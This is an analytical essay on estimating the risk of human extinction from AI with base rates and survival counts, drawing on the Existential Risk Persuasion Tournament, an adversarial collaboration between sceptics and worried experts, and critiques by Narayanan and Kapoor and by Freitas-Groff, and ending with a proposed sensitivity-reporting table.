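Forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and adjust it for the case at hand. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included forecasts about extinction. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on particular risks. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

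Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, the institute rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting what the other forecasters would say. It counted AI as having caused extinction if AI reduced the human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave this a probability of 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The median AI expert gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3% for the same years.

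Dividing up these forecasts gives a rough hazard rate for each period.

| Period | Superforecasters, risk per year | AI experts, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

Neither group expected a constant hazard in calendar time. The superforecasters' rate rises more than 500-fold from the first period to the last, while the experts' rate peaks between 2030 and 2050. For the ten years from late 2026, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of about 0.009%, and the experts' imply about 0.3%. Both are below the 1% that results from a first-year probability of 1 in 1,000.

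The superforecasters also put the risk of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.0043%. Good base rates exist for this danger, and their estimate was close to the 0.0065% that a prior based on the lifespans of mammal species gives for the same period. Their figure for AI was nearly 90 times higher. Most of the arguments that Hadshar lists for and against that figure concern mechanisms, such as whether AI could reach people in remote places or would have a reason to try. They rarely draw on past frequencies, although some forecasters pointed out that earlier predictions about advanced AI had a poor record.

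Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not reach agreement, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to it.

### Why sceptics and worried experts disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a study in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree about AI risk. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, counting both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

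Much of the gap came from the groups' choice of reference class. Misunderstanding does not explain it, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which resembles counting calendar years. The worried participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. Humans caused those extinctions, so their own long survival offers no reassurance. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how many species died out after humans arose.

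The sceptics used a base rate for arguments as well as one for events. Long chains of reasoning about the future, without direct evidence for each step, have often been wrong. One sceptic gave the millennium bug as an example of a predicted danger that had little to do with what happened. This record is a reasonable ground for caution, but it has the same defect as a count of humanity's survival. Nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had been correct, so every such prediction on record has failed.

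The groups disagreed more about when AI would turn out badly than about whether it would. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, the median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The worried group placed most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics placed most of it after. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups may have differed as much in the timescale they assumed as in their priors.

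Events since then have not settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, all resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either, since it would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

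### Whether any reference class fits AI

The companion article also contains some support for survival counts. Simple rules did well in the tournament, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The forecasters' combined median only weakly beat a forecast of no change, and there was no evidence that it beat extending the existing trend. People who forecast unprecedented events tend to be less reliable than they think, and using a count at least restrains them. But a forecast of no change scores well whether the true risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so its success cannot help an estimator choose between the two.

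One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that a sceptic can simply point to history, since nobody has ever built AGI or any technology certain to kill everyone, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. This is a fair way to assign the burden of proof in a debate, but using it to set probabilities assumes that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way, which is the point in dispute.

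In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using past events to estimate the risk of extinction by AI. They accept that no reference class is exactly right and that some fit better than others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough for insurance. They think the reference classes for extinction by AI fit extremely poorly. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

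They also argue that a good track record cannot make up for the lack of a reference class. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. A person can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands.

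Freitas-Groff takes the opposite view and collects as many reference classes as he can. Depending on how he weights and interprets them, the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One of his classes is earlier inventions that seemed threatening at the time. Applying the Jeffreys prior to this class, he gets estimates from 0.6%, if humanity has survived about 80 such inventions, to 6.3%, if it has survived about 7. He points out that these figures depend heavily on the prior. The chance of surviving seven such inventions would be below 1% only if each had a risk of extinction above 49%.

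Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or a low figure. The high figures in his collection depend largely on what humans did to other animals. His reply is a good defence of listing reference classes but a weaker one of averaging them, because he chose the weights himself and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 could support almost any policy.

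The lack of a reference class does not show that the risk is low. Worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study listed the difficulty of using base rates as an argument for higher risk, since it removes the main reason to expect things to go on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same difficulty and conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such forecasts, adding that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

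Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks that they also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point, about legitimacy, is that a government that imposes burdens on people should be able to explain the probability behind its decision. Survival counts can provide only part of that explanation. Anyone can check the arithmetic that turns 1 in 1,000 a year into 1% a decade, but the 1 in 1,000 needs a separate justification, and fourteen years without an extinction do not justify it.

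### What to report

Anyone who uses a survival count to estimate AI risk should state the trial, the start date, the clock and the prior, and show how the estimate changes when each is replaced with at least one serious alternative. If the main estimate counts calendar years since 2012, with a first-year probability of 1 in 1,000 and one virtual success, the report could look like this.

| Choice | Main estimate | Rival | Ten-year risk under the rival |
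|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | One year | One month, with the same prior converted to months | 0.98% |
| Start date | 2012 | 1956 | 0.93% |
| Start date | 2012 | 2023 | 0.99% |
| Clock | Calendar years | Doublings of compute, with the same first-year risk | 1.05% |
| Clock | Calendar years | Total compute, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the coming year | 99.96% |
| Prior | First-year probability of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 14% |
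| Prior | First-year probability of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

The main estimate is 0.98%, and it would be 0.99% without the fourteen-year survival record. A report should include both figures so that readers can see how little the record changes the estimate. It should also define the outcome, including whether deliberate misuse by people counts, and include the source of the first-year probability.

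Some alternatives should be rejected, and the report should explain why. Total compute is implausible because it treats every calculation as equally dangerous, not because 99.96% is alarming. Alternative priors are harder to dismiss. Someone who prefers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 has to argue from what AI systems can do, who controls them and how they might fail.
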